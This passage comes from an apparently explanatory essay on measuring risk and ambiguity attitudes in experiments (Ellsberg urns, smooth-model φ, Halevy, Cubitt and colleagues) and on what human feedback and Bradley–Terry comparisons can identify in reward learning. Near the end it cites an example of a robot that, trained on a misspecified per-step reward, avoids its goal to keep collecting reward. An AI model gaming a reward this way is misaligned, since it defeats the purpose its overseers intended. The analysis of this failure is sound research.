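| 0.30 or 0.70 | φ(y) = y^0.20 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | φ(y) = y^0.50 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | φ(y) = y^0.82 |
| 0 or 1 | φ(y) = y^0.909 |

An approximation in *Belief hedges* explains the pattern. Let b be the amount by which the answers for an event and its opposite fall short of 1, and let σ² be the variance of the event's chance across the person's models. If σ² is small,

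b ≈ σ²·A,

where A is the average of −φ″/φ′ at her average chances for the event and its opposite. For the respondent, σ² is 0.0625 and A is 1, so the formula gives 0.0625 against an exact figure of 0.067. The analyst observes only the product, not σ² or A separately.

The experimenter can break the tie by stating the possible mixtures. Compare the respondent with the person in the last row, who thinks that the urn holds only one colour. If both accept whatever mixtures the experimenter states and weight them equally, their matching probabilities for red are:

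| What the experimenter says about red's share | Respondent | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.65 | 46.65 |
| 25 or 75 percent | 46.65 | 49.4 |
| 10 or 90 percent | 40.0 | 48.3 |
| 0 or 100 percent | 25.0 | 46.65 |

However, the people being tested must adopt the stated models. Berger and Bosetti told participants that both experts had excellent track records, and kept the number of balls secret so that participants had little other information. They acknowledge that some may have had other models in mind. Suppose the respondent hears "25 or 75" but gives a third of the weight to each of these and a third to an even mixture. She will say 47.75 percent, and an analyst who assumes only two models will estimate an exponent of 0.66 instead of her true exponent of 0.5.

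Varying the spread between the models tests whether one φ fits all of her answers, provided that φ stays the same while her beliefs change. A wider spread also makes ambiguity aversion easier to detect, since the shortfall grows roughly with the variance. But varying the spread may not reveal the hidden third model. If she also adds an even mixture to "10 or 90", she will say 43.2 percent, and the analyst will estimate an exponent of 0.65, which agrees with his other estimate but is also wrong.

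The experimenter could also fix the weights, as *Eliciting ambiguity aversion in unknown and in compound lotteries* (Attanasi, Gollier and colleagues, 2014) did. Participants gave selling prices for bets on an urn of ten white and orange balls. For one group, ten draws from a larger urn with equal numbers of each colour determined its contents. For another, all eleven possible mixtures were equally likely. The average chance of white is one half in both cases, but the second procedure makes extreme mixtures much more likely. A respondent who treats the mixtures as models and applies φ has a matching probability of 48.6 percent in the first case and 41.7 percent in the second.

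Once she knows the weights, though, the bet is a compound lottery, and if she reduces it to a single lottery, she will say 50 percent in both cases. The method measures φ only if she treats this kind of compound lottery the same way she treats ambiguity. Attanasi and colleagues had a third group, who did not know the contents of the larger urn.

Researchers can use symmetry to infer the weights instead of stating them to participants. Berger and Bosetti's experts differed only in their names and assessments, so participants had no evident reason to trust one more than the other, and Berger and Bosetti weighted them equally in the analysis. This assumes that participants see the symmetry too, but an optimistic participant may believe whichever expert promises the larger prize. Asking about both colours can expose a preference for one expert, but symmetry doesn't reveal which mixtures a person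 has in mind when nobody has stated any.

After measuring φ on urns with stated mixtures, the analyst can return to the original urn. If φ has an exponent of 0.5 and the respondent has two equally weighted models of that urn, her 46.65 percent implies chances of about 25 and 75 percent under the two models. This assumes that her φ is the same for both kinds of urn.

### Events outside the laboratory

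Real events seldom come with a list of models or an obvious symmetry. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two indices of ambiguity attitude that do not require the analyst to know a person's beliefs. Their 2016 working paper of the same title illustrates why unknown beliefs are a problem, using the example of someone who would rather bet on a rise in the copper price than on a coin toss. She may like ambiguity, or she may expect the price to rise.

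Their method divides the possibilities into three events, of which exactly one will happen. In their experiment, the Amsterdam stock index could fall by more than 0.2 percent, rise by more than 0.2 percent, or stay in between while the experiment ran. Participants gave a matching probability for a €20 prize on each event and on each pair of events. Let m_s be the average answer for the single events and m_c the average for the pairs. The indices are

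b = 1 − m_c − m_s for ambiguity aversion, and

a = 1 − 3(m_c − m_s) for insensitivity to likelihood.

An ambiguity-neutral person's probabilities for the three single events add up to 1, so their average, m_s, is one third. Each event belongs to two pairs, so her probabilities for the three pairs add up to 2 and their average, m_c, is two thirds. Both indices are then 0, whatever she believes about the stock market.

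Two hypothetical investors have opposite views of the market. Each investor's matching probability for an event is 0.7 times the probability he assigns to it, plus 10 percentage points.

| Event | First investor's belief | His answer | Second investor's belief | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 20 | 24 | 60 | 52 |
| Steady | 50 | 45 | 30 | 31 |
| Rises | 30 | 31 | 10 | 17 |
| Steady or rises | 80 | 66 | 40 | 38 |
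| Falls or rises | 50 | 45 | 70 | 59 |
| Falls or steady | 70 | 59 | 90 | 73 |

For both investors, m_s is 0.333 and m_c is 0.567, so b = 0.10 and a = 0.30. The answers for an event and its opposite add up to 90 instead of 100. With an insensitivity index of 0.30, an investor's answer rises by only 7 points when he considers an event 10 points more likely. He therefore prefers unknown odds for unlikely events and avoids them for likely ones. A single question about an unlikely event would make him look ambiguity seeking.

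Baillon and colleagues interpret b as reflecting motivation and a as reflecting understanding. In support, they found that time pressure increased a but did not affect b.

A smooth model with a concave φ cannot reproduce the investors' answers. By Jensen's inequality, φ(m) is at most φ of the person's average chance, so her matching probability m cannot exceed that chance, even for an unlikely event. The respondent's φ implies slightly negative insensitivity. If she thinks that one of three colours makes up half of an urn and the other two a quarter each, but has no idea which colour is the common one, her indices are b = 0.015 and a = −0.012. The working paper reports that a is usually positive, so an analyst who fits a concave φ to real answers may leave out an important part of people's attitudes.

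The indices can separate belief from attitude if the analyst accepts a different theory. In one version of the maxmin model, a person starts from a baseline probability but allows for a share ε of any other distribution. She then gives a weight of α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. *Belief hedges* shows that in this model a = ε and b = (2α − 1)ε. Both investors would have ε = 0.3, which describes their uncertainty, and α = ⅔, which describes their attitude. In the smooth model, b is still approximately the product of σ² and A, so the confound remains.

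The choice of events also matters. *Belief hedges* describes an urn with 90 numbered balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person who looks ambiguity neutral when the three events are red, odd but not red, and even but not red may not look neutral when they are red, black and yellow. Baillon and colleagues recommend avoiding events that seem less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent likely, because people's answers about such events are irregular. For larger sets of possibilities, they show how to choose events so that beliefs still cancel. For b, every possible outcome must appear in exactly half of the events.

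### Mixing bets

Matching probabilities compare an uncertain event with known odds. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, looks instead at whether a person will give up some chance of winning to avoid depending on the event at all. She has three options:

- bet on the event, for a chance q of the prize if it happens
- bet against it, for a chance 1 − q of the prize if it doesn't happen
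- mix, for a chance q(1 − q) of the prize in either case.

Suppose an ambiguity-neutral person thinks the event has probability p. Betting on it gives her a chance pq, which is better than mixing if p is above 1 − q. Betting against it gives her a chance (1 − p)(1 − q), which is better than mixing if p is below 1 − q. Mixing is therefore never her only best choice. If someone prefers to mix at several values of q, no single probability explains those choices.

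At q = ½, the respondent finds a bet on either colour as good as a known 23.3 percent chance, while mixing gives her 25 percent. She mixes whenever 1 − q is between 0.4665 and 0.5335. These limits are her matching probability for red and 1 minus her matching probability for black, so we learn nothing new about her from the three options. The person who thinks the urn holds only one colour has the same limits.

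In a finer version, participants divide lottery tickets between the event and its opposite. The respondent splits her tickets only when 1 − q is between 0.433 and 0.567. The other person splits his at any odds, because putting all his tickets on one colour would leave him no chance under one of his models. In theory this distinguishes them, but at q = 0.6 she puts all her tickets on red and he puts less than 2 percent of his on black, a difference that ordinary carelessness could hide.

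Schmidt proves that for ambiguity-averse people in several models, including the smooth model, the values of 1 − q at which they mix lie within the range of probabilities they consider possible. For a maxmin person the two ranges are equal. In the smooth model, the mixing range approaches the full range of beliefs as the prize grows, provided the coefficient −φ″/φ′ stays above some positive number. Someone with the respondent's beliefs and the exponential φ with α = 1.08 would mix when 1 − q is between 0.464 and 0.536 for the original prize, but between 0.259 and 0.741 for a prize with ten times the utility. The respondent's own coefficient falls towards zero as utility rises, and a larger prize would not widen her range.

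The method also assumes that people follow expected utility for known odds, and it doesn't reveal the range of beliefs of someone who likes ambiguity. In a pilot with 43 participants, 15 percent mixed at two or more values of q even when they knew the odds, so some mixing probably reflects mistakes.

### A minimal set of questions

In the urn example, a short set of questions is enough to estimate the respondent's attitudes to both risk and ambiguity, given a formula for each of u and φ. In the table, "match" means asking her what known chance of winning 100 she considers as good as a bet on the stated colour.

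| Question | Her answer | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an even lottery on 100 or 0, and on 100 or 25 | 25 and 56.25 | Mistaking risk aversion for ambiguity aversion, or probability weighting for curved utility |
| Match red from the known urn | 50% | Blaming ambiguity for a misunderstanding of the list |
| Match red from the unknown urn | 46.65% | Assuming that she treats unknown odds like known ones |
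| Match black from the unknown urn | 46.65% | Mistaking a belief about the colours for an attitude |
| Match red when its share is 25 or 75 percent | 46.65% | Mistaking great uncertainty about the odds for strong ambiguity aversion |
| Match red when its share is 10 or 90 percent | 40% | Choosing the wrong formula for φ |
| Repeat one of the matching questions later | The same | Mistaking random variation for an attitude |

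The lists need steps finer than five points. With five-point steps, the respondent switches between 45 and 50 percent, and an ambiguity-neutral person who is indifferent at 50 could fill in the list identically. Choosing between formulas for φ takes even more precision, since the exponential φ that fits her earlier answers predicts 41.6 percent in the sixth row and the square root predicts 40. For a natural event, the analyst can replace the questions about the unknown urn with the six questions about three events and their pairs. He can no longer state the possible mixtures, so to separate her uncertainty from her attitude he has to assume that the φ he measured with urns also applies to the event.

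## What experiments measuring both attitudes have found

Experimenters have measured both attitudes in students and policy makers. Most found some ambiguity aversion on average, but also many people who showed none. They disagree more about whether people who are averse to ambiguity also tend to be averse to risk, and whether ambiguity aversion is anything more than difficulty with compound lotteries. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how they asked their questions.

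### Do people's prices fit the smooth model?

Attanasi and colleagues gave ten tasks to 105 graduate students in economics in Toulouse. Five tasks used an urn with equal numbers of white and orange balls. The other five used an urn whose contents the students did not know, although two thirds of the students knew the odds of each possible mixture.

The experiment measured each attitude in two ways. A student chose one lottery from a menu in which a higher average prize came with a wider spread, then stated the lowest price at which she would sell it. One menu offered €19 or €14, €22 or €12, €28 or €8, and €34 or €4, all at even odds. She counted as ambiguity averse if she named a lower price or chose a safer lottery with the uncertain urn, and the other measure did not move in the opposite direction.

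By this rule, 45 students were ambiguity averse, 29 were neutral and 18 were ambiguity loving. The rule did not classify the other 13. Seven named lower prices for the uncertain urn but chose riskier lotteries, and six did the reverse.

In further tasks, the students received some information about the uncertain urn. The smooth model predicts that ruling out the worst mixtures should raise a student's price and ruling out the best should lower it. Narrowing the range from both ends should bring an ambiguity-averse student's price closer to her price for the known urn. Of the 92 students whom the rule could classify, 70 named prices in the predicted order.

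That is 76 percent, but this figure overstates the support for the model. Of the 70 students who fitted the model, 25 were ambiguity-neutral, and for them it makes the same predictions as expected utility. Among the ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-loving students, 45 of 63 fitted. The 13 students outside the classification also count against the model, because it predicts that the two measures will agree in these tasks.

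The measures were also coarse. Suppose the example respondent's amounts are in euros. From the menu above, she would choose the lottery that pays €22 or €12, which she values at €16.62 when the odds are known. If all eleven mixtures of the ten balls were equally likely and she treated them as models, she would value it at €16.55. Students could choose from only eleven prices, here in whole euros, so she would name the same price both times. She would also pick the same lottery again, and so be classified as ambiguity neutral. Attanasi and colleagues acknowledge that people with a mild attitude to ambiguity could be classified as neutral.

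Of the students, 13 of 34 were ambiguity averse when draws from an urn with equal numbers of each colour had determined the contents, 15 of 29 when every mixture was equally likely, and 17 of 29 when nobody told them the odds. The smooth model predicts a rise like this, but even the largest of these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and prices did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who guessed that the urn held more winning balls were also less likely to be classified as ambiguity averse. Asking about both colours would have reduced this confusion between beliefs and ambiguity attitudes.

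### Does only the worst case matter?

Epstein's second thought experiment suggested a way to distinguish the smooth model from maxmin expected utility, which ranks bets only by their worst-case expected utility. An ambiguity-averse person gains from letting a coin flip choose between bets on two independently filled urns under the smooth model, but not under maxmin.

*Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2019) reports an experiment with 97 students in Tilburg. The students valued bets on a card drawn from a deck of five black and five red cards. The deck had either one or four spades, and either one or four hearts. One bet paid €20 if the card was a spade, and another paid the same if it was a heart. A mixed bet paid €20 for either suit, but only if a die also came up even.

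When separate draws determined the numbers of spades and hearts, the mixed bet gave some protection, because a deck with few spades might still have many hearts. In a control condition, a single draw determined both numbers, so the deck always had as many hearts as spades and the mixed bet gave no protection.

With a prize of 100 and equal weight on every possible deck, the respondent would value the bet on spades at 5.06. She would value the mixed bet at 5.63 with separate draws and at 5.06 with a single draw. A maxmin person would value all three equally, and so would someone who weighs only the worst and best cases.

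Based on a different pair of bets, 31 students were ambiguity averse, 50 were neutral and 16 were ambiguity seeking. With separate draws, the ambiguity-averse students valued the mixed bet on average €1.06 more than the bets on a single suit, compared with €0.12 in the control condition. Twenty-one of the 31 valued the mixed bet more with separate draws, three valued it the same and seven valued it less.

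The smooth model therefore fits ambiguity-averse people better than the worst-case view does, but it is wrong about a third of them. The results are less clear for the other students. Nine of the 16 ambiguity-seeking students also valued the mixed bet more with separate draws, although the smooth model predicts that they would avoid it. Twenty-four of the 50 neutral students priced the mixed bet differently from the bets on a single suit, which neither theory explains.

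Dembo and colleagues tested a model that weighs the worst case against the best. They used data from people who divided 50 budgets among three states, two of which had unknown probabilities. In this model, an ambiguity-averse person often claims equal amounts in those two states, even when one costs more, because equal amounts remove the ambiguity. One participant claimed equal amounts in nearly every round.

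Dembo and colleagues scored each model by how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets before her choices no longer contradicted it. A score of 0.9 means shrinking every budget by 10 percent. Expected utility with equal probabilities scored above 0.9 for 28.6 percent of the 154 participants. That share rose to 50 percent when each person was matched with whichever of two other models scored higher for her, either the model with a worst and a best case or one that uses equal probabilities without requiring expected utility. No model in a broad class that includes the smooth model could have scored above 0.9 for more than 68.2 percent of participants.

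Some failures of expected utility in these data have causes other than ambiguity. A comparison group of 168 people made the same kind of choices with three known probabilities, and expected utility fitted their choices about equally well. Many people in both groups made choices that contradicted each other, or chose an allocation when a plainly better one was available.

Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model, so we cannot judge from their results how well it fits. Its predictions depend on u, φ and μ together, and a change in the scale of utility can offset a change in φ. Cubitt and colleagues add that a person with a smooth, concave φ divides a budget in a way that is hard to distinguish from what expected utility predicts. Greater ambiguity aversion affects her choices much as greater risk aversion would, so an analyst with only budget data could easily mistake one for the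 other.

### Disagreeing experts and higher stakes

Berger and Bosetti measured attitudes to known odds and to disagreement between experts, first with students at Bocconi University in Milan and then with policy makers at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference. Most participants disliked both kinds of uncertainty, but disliked the experts' disagreement more. In the smooth model, this means that v, the utility function for bets about which model is right, is more sharply curved than u, so φ is concave. They discarded price lists with more than one switching point, so the results describe only people who filled in the lists consistently.

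They also examined how the attitudes change with the stakes. As the amounts rose, aversion to the experts' disagreement fell in absolute terms but grew in relative terms. They found that the coefficient −φ″/φ′ falls as people become better off, while the relative coefficient, which multiplies it by the level of utility, stays constant. The journal version, *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty*, reports the same two properties.

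The respondent's φ has both properties. Her coefficient of ambiguity aversion is 1/(2y), which falls from 2 at a utility of 0.25 to 0.67 at a utility of 0.75, and the coefficient times y is always 0.5. An exponential φ has neither property. The results therefore give an analyst some reason to choose a power function for φ, provided that he keeps the zero point of utility fixed.

Baillon and Placido's 2019 experiment also found that ambiguity aversion tended to fall as people became better off. Both results are evidence against constant ambiguity aversion, which many analysts assume because the exponential function is convenient. An analyst who assumed it for the respondent would overestimate how much she dislikes ambiguity once both her prizes rise.

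### Is ambiguity aversion only trouble with compound lotteries?

People may dislike the unknown urn because they do not know the odds, or because they dislike any bet that chance settles in two stages, even with known odds. A compound lottery with known odds can separate these explanations. For example, if a fair coin decides whether an urn holds only red or only black balls, the chance of drawing red is one half, and someone who multiplies out the probabilities should treat this urn like one with equal numbers of each colour.

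Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked 142 people for selling prices for bets on four urns of ten balls. The first two were Ellsberg's known and unknown urns. In the third, every number of red balls from 0 to 10 was equally likely, and the fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. Participants chose which colour to bet on. The first 104 could win 2 Canadian dollars on each urn, and the other 38 could win 20.

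The table shows what two people from earlier examples would say about the three urns with known odds. The respondent might multiply out the probabilities, or she might apply φ to the possible mixtures as if she didn't know their odds. Her colleague, who has linear utility and weights each probability p as p², applies his weights to the odds in each mixture and again to the chances of the mixtures.

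| Contents of the urn | Respondent, multiplying out | Respondent, applying φ | Colleague, weighting twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Any number of red, equally likely | 25 | 17.41 | 16.82 |
| All red or all black, equally likely | 25 | 6.25 | 25 |

The colleague's answers follow the economist Uzi Segal's 1987 theory. If the colleague thinks every possible mixture in the unknown urn is equally likely, he will also value a bet on it at 16.82. He looks ambiguity averse only because he weights the probabilities at each stage.

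Of Halevy's 142 participants, 23 gave the same price for all three urns with known odds, and 22 of those also gave that price for the unknown urn. The remaining participant was among the 114 who priced the unknown urn differently from the simple urn with known odds. If pricing the three known urns alike were unrelated to ambiguity attitude, 18 or 19 of those 114 would have done so. The participants who did not multiply out the probabilities showed two patterns about equally often, one like the respondent's when she applies φ and one like her colleague's.

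However, the counts may exaggerate the link. Halevy required exactly equal prices, and both tests use the price of the known urn. Someone who values every urn at 25 but carelessly says 26 for the known one fails both tests. Carelessness alone would not produce the two orderings in the table, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Berger and Bosetti found a much weaker link. In their version, participants chose directly between urns and could say they were indifferent. When a coin flip decided whether an urn would be all red or all black, most participants treated it like an evenly mixed one. They did not do so when one expert said the urn was all red and another said it was all black, and their reactions in this case were closely related to their reactions to Ellsberg's unknown urn.

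Part of the difference may come from how the question is asked. People who compare two options directly can easily say they are indifferent, whereas people who price each option separately rarely state the same price by accident. Direct comparison may make indifference too easy to report, since a person with a slight preference loses little by hiding it. Cubitt and colleagues did not offer indifference as an answer because it is hard to reward people for giving it truthfully.

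Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, used price lists to compare these cases more closely. They asked 125 Bocconi students to value nine bets on the colour of a card, each paying €20 or nothing. In some bets, the deck was either 25 or 75 percent red, like the urn the respondent imagines. The experimenters drew the deck from a pile and told the students either that the pile held equal numbers of the two kinds or that the proportion was unknown. If the respondent multiplies out known odds, she will value a bet with a prize of 100 at 25 when the numbers are equal and at 21.76 when the proportion is unknown.

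The students' ambiguity attitudes were related to their values for both versions, but more strongly to their values for the version with the unknown proportion. The link with known odds tended to disappear in simpler tasks and among students who understood probability better. This would help explain why Halevy found a close link, since one of his urns had eleven possible mixtures.

Aydogan and colleagues also included piles that consisted mostly of the two stated kinds of deck but might contain others. People's reactions to these piles fell between their reactions to the unknown proportion and to Ellsberg's urn, but the unknown proportion still accounted for most of the ambiguity attitude. An analyst who states two models can therefore worry less that participants are considering a third, although any given participant still might be.

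A follow-up by Cubitt and colleagues further supports Halevy. They repeated their experiment with 86 other students, this time telling them the odds of each possible deck. The two bets used to classify people now offered the same known chance of winning, but 36 of the students still priced them differently. The difference between the two prices was not significantly smaller than in the original experiment.

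Some of the 36 were probably careless, and careless answers should favour each bet about equally often. In the follow-up, where the odds were known, 20 of the 86 students preferred the bet that the first experiment treated as unambiguous, and 16 preferred the other. In the original experiment, where the odds were unknown, the numbers were 31 and 16 out of 97. The excess on the ambiguity-averse side was therefore 15 students with unknown odds and 4 with known odds, which suggests that unknown odds increased the preference for the unambiguous bet. The comparison is only suggestive, because Cubitt and colleagues ran the two experiments at different times and did not assign students to them at random.

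In a 2015 experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, many ambiguity-neutral people failed to multiply out the odds in compound lotteries, and a significant share of those who did multiply them out were still sensitive to ambiguity. Trouble with compound lotteries cannot explain why the second group was sensitive to ambiguity. But it can distort a measurement of φ, especially when the experimenter tells people the odds of many different mixtures and assumes that they react as they would if the odds were unknown.

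### Are risk-averse people also ambiguity averse?

Attanasi and colleagues list several earlier studies in which risk-averse people also tended to be ambiguity averse, two that found no relation, and one, by Andersen and colleagues, that found risk-averse people who liked ambiguity. Chakravarty and Roy's 2009 experiment, one of the studies that found a positive relation, used price lists to measure both attitudes. Over gains, participants were on average risk averse and ambiguity neutral, but those who were more averse to risk tended to be more averse to ambiguity. Over losses, they were on average risk seeking and mildly ambiguity seeking.

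The Toulouse results suggest the opposite relationship. When the odds were known, 61 percent of the ambiguity-loving students chose the safest lottery on the menu described above, which paid €19 or €14, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the ambiguity-averse students.

The design could have produced some of this pattern. Students who had chosen the safest lottery could not move to a safer one when the urn became uncertain, and those who had chosen the riskiest could not move to a riskier one. In line with this explanation, the correlation between choosing a riskier lottery and being ambiguity averse was 0.42 when ambiguity aversion was measured with the menu, and 0.24 when it was measured with selling prices.

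Mistakes can also create a negative correlation between measured risk aversion and measured ambiguity aversion. Suppose that many people have the respondent's utility function and are ambiguity neutral, so they value both the known and the unknown bet at 25. They all correctly report 25 for the unknown bet, but half report 20 for the known bet and half report 30. An analyst who fits power functions estimates a relative risk aversion of 0.57 for the first half and concludes that they like ambiguity. He estimates 0.42 for the second half and concludes that they dislike it. He therefore finds that the more risk-averse people are less ambiguity averse, even though everyone has the same preferences.

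The analyst can avoid this by asking about the known urn twice, using one answer to measure risk aversion and the other as the benchmark for ambiguity aversion. If the mistakes in the two answers are unrelated, they no longer push the two measures in opposite directions.

Unrelated mistakes cause a different problem, which is that they hide a real correlation. Let the reliability of a measure be the correlation between two independent measurements of the same attitude. Then

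observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

In the Toulouse experiment, the two measures of risk aversion correlated at up to 0.46, and the two measures of ambiguity aversion at only 0.18. If we treat these as rough reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 between the attitudes would show up as about 0.14. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this means dividing the observed correlation by about 0.29, which also magnifies any chance variation in it. The formula only works if the errors in the risk and ambiguity measures are unrelated, so it does not help when both measures use the same answer.

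Even with perfect measurements, the correlation would depend on how we define ambiguity aversion. In the smooth model, φ measures how much more averse a person is to uncertainty about the models than to risk with known odds. The respondent has an exponent of ½ in u and ¼ in v, so her φ has an exponent of ¼ ÷ ½ = ½. Her more risk-averse neighbour has an exponent of ¼ in u. If his exponent in v is also ¼, his φ has an exponent of 1 and he is ambiguity neutral, even though he is just as averse to uncertainty about the models as she is.

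If attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty were unrelated across people, more risk-averse people would tend to have a less concave φ. The same people could then show no correlation between u and v but a negative one between u and φ, so studies that disagree about the correlation may have measured different things.

### How much people differ, and how far the answers depend on the method

The share of people who show no ambiguity attitude varies widely between experiments:

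| Experiment | People classified | Ambiguity neutral | How they gave their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy | 142 | 20% | A separate selling price for each urn |
| Attanasi and colleagues | 92 | 32% | A choice from a menu and one of eleven selling prices |
| Cubitt and colleagues | 97 | 52% | Two price lists side by side on one screen |

Cubitt and colleagues mention two other experiments in which about 60 and 73 percent of people were ambiguity neutral or close to it. In their own experiment, they designed the screens to make it easy to give two bets the same value. Halevy asked people to price each bet separately, so those with no preference could more easily give different prices by accident.

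The payment method may also matter. Halevy paid participants for every urn, while the other two experiments paid for one task chosen at random. A person who notices this can use the random choice of task to hedge against ambiguity, as the respondent could by betting on both colours. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, and about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single combined gamble. They think their own data are less affected because participants saw 50 different budgets one at a time and could hardly plan across them.

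The three experiments in the table measured each person on a single occasion, so they cannot show how long attitudes to risk and ambiguity last. Even within one session, a person's apparent ambiguity attitude can change with the task, as the correlation of 0.18 in Toulouse shows. Apparent risk attitudes can change with the task too. Zhou and Hey found correlations as low as 0.04 between two methods of measuring them, although in Toulouse the results from the two methods were closer for risk than for ambiguity.

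Average ambiguity aversion can hide most of the variation between people. The 97 students in Tilburg were classified by how they valued a pair of bets, and on average they valued the unambiguous bet €0.45 more than the ambiguous one. The 31 ambiguity-averse students valued the unambiguous bet €1.90 more, the 50 neutral students valued the two equally, and the 16 ambiguity-seeking students valued the unambiguous bet €0.93 less. Applying the average to everyone would predict ambiguity aversion for 66 students who showed none.

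## What different kinds of human feedback can identify

People in these experiments differed widely in how they treated unknown odds, so a developer cannot assume that every rater has the same ambiguity attitude. The developer has to learn each rater's attitude from their answers, and whether that is possible depends on what the rater compared. Some comparisons identify a rater's utility function, meaning that unlimited data would determine it up to an added constant and a positive multiple. Others cannot distinguish raters with quite different preferences, however many comparisons the developer collects.

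### What a system that maximises expected reward needs

This kind of system assigns each outcome x a reward r(x), estimates how likely each outcome is under each option, and picks the option with the highest expected reward. This is the expected utility calculation with r in place of u.

To choose among lotteries as the example respondent would, the system needs a reward that matches her utility u, up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant. A reward of x/100 ranks sums of money correctly, but a system using it would give up a sure 40 for an even bet on 100 or 0, which is worth only 25 to her.

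The system, rather than the reward, supplies the probabilities. This helps when the system has better information than the rater, because it can combine that information with her values. But it also means that the reward cannot represent her dislike of unknown odds.

### Why no reward on outcomes fits Ellsberg's preference

Let r be any reward on outcomes, and let p be the probability that the system gives to drawing red from the unknown urn. The two bets on that urn have these expected rewards:

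red: p·r(100) + (1 − p)·r(0)

black: (1 − p)·r(100) + p·r(0).

The expected rewards of the two bets on the unknown urn add up to r(100) + r(0), whatever p is. A bet on the known urn has an expected reward of ½r(100) + ½r(0), so two such bets have the same total. So if the system ranks the unknown bet on red below a known bet, it must rank the unknown bet on black above a known bet. The respondent values both unknown bets at 21.76 and the known bet at 25, and no choice of r and p can reproduce those valuations.

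The proof makes no assumption about r, so a larger reward model or more training data would not help. Considering several possible mixtures of balls would not help either, because the system would average the expected rewards using its weights for the mixtures, which is the same as using the average probability as p. With the respondent's two models, that average is one half, so all the bets have the same expected reward. To prefer the known urn, the system would have to apply a curved function such as φ to the expected rewards before averaging them.

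One way round the proof is to treat "100 won from the unknown urn" as a separate outcome with a lower reward. If losing has a reward of 0 and the odds are even, a reward of 0.933 for this win gives the bet an expected reward of 0.4665, which matches her price of 21.76. But if the system then opens the urn and finds 75 red balls, its expected reward for the bet on red is 0.75 × 0.933 = 0.70, which is equivalent to a sure 49. It would take a sure 50 instead, although the bet is now worth 56.25 to her. The error arises because the system still gives the win a lower reward once the odds are known, when she only minded not knowing them.

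### Scores on whole answers

The proof is easier to avoid when scores are given to answers. Lambert describes RLHF as adjusting a language model at the level of whole responses, and a developer can give any two responses any scores. "Bet on red from the unknown urn" and "bet on black from the unknown urn" can both score 0.4665, while "bet on the known urn" scores 0.5 and "take a sure 23" scores 0.48. These scores rank all four answers as the respondent does. Each score combines her utility, her ambiguity index and her beliefs about the urn.

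The developer cannot work backwards from such a number to her values for the outcomes. Suppose he knows only that an even bet has an expected reward of 0.5. Several pairs of rewards fit, and they disagree as soon as the odds change:

| Reward for winning | Reward for losing | Expected reward at 50 percent | Expected reward at 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
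| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose feedback determines only the expected reward of each action under one set of odds for its outcomes. If an action's odds later change, then for any number, some reward function that fits the feedback gives the action that expected reward under the new odds.

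The same problem arises when the system has information that the respondent lacked. If the system knows that the unknown urn holds 25 red balls, a score of 0.4665 still ranks the bet on red above a sure 15, although the respondent would value the bet at 6.25 if she knew this too. If the urn holds 75 red balls, the score ranks the bet below a sure 23, although she would value the bet at 56.25. The score is correct only for choices made with the same information she had when she gave it.

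### What Bradley–Terry comparisons fix

Researchers who study reward learning usually write the Bradley–Terry formula for trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did and what happened. The return G of a trajectory is the total reward along it, and it takes the place of the score r in the formula. The difference in returns is also multiplied by a number β, which is higher for a rater who makes fewer errors. Rearranging the formula gives

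G_A − G_B = (1/β)·ln[ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ].

Each percentage therefore determines one difference in return, and these differences can be added. With β = 1, if A's return is 1 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, then A's is 3 higher than C's, and the rater should prefer A to C about 95 percent of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when β is given, such comparisons of complete trajectories determine the returns up to an additive constant. If β also has to be estimated, the comparisons determine the returns only up to an additive constant and a positive multiple.

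The rewards for individual steps are less certain. Suppose a developer adds 5 to the reward whenever a robot enters a particular room and subtracts 5 whenever it leaves. If later rewards aren't discounted, every route that starts and ends outside the room keeps the same return. Comparing such routes can't reveal the change, but the change is harmless because the best route stays the same.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can do harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Raters usually compare stretches of equal length, and for those a reward of +1 per step would produce exactly the same choices. A robot trained on the +1 reward would avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting reward.

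### Sure outcomes and the role of mistakes

The formula is consistent with the earlier result that a ranking of sure outcomes contains no evidence about risk attitude, because the formula relies on the rater's mistakes. If she never makes any, her comparisons show only which outcome she prefers.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning either 9 or 11, depending on the version, or losing 10. A rater who compares only the results prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing in both versions. But the risky action has a higher expected reward than the safe one when the win is worth 11, and a lower one when it is worth 9.

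If she makes mistakes in the way the formula assumes, their frequency shows how far apart the outcomes are, so noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the form of the noise and does not hold for many other kinds.

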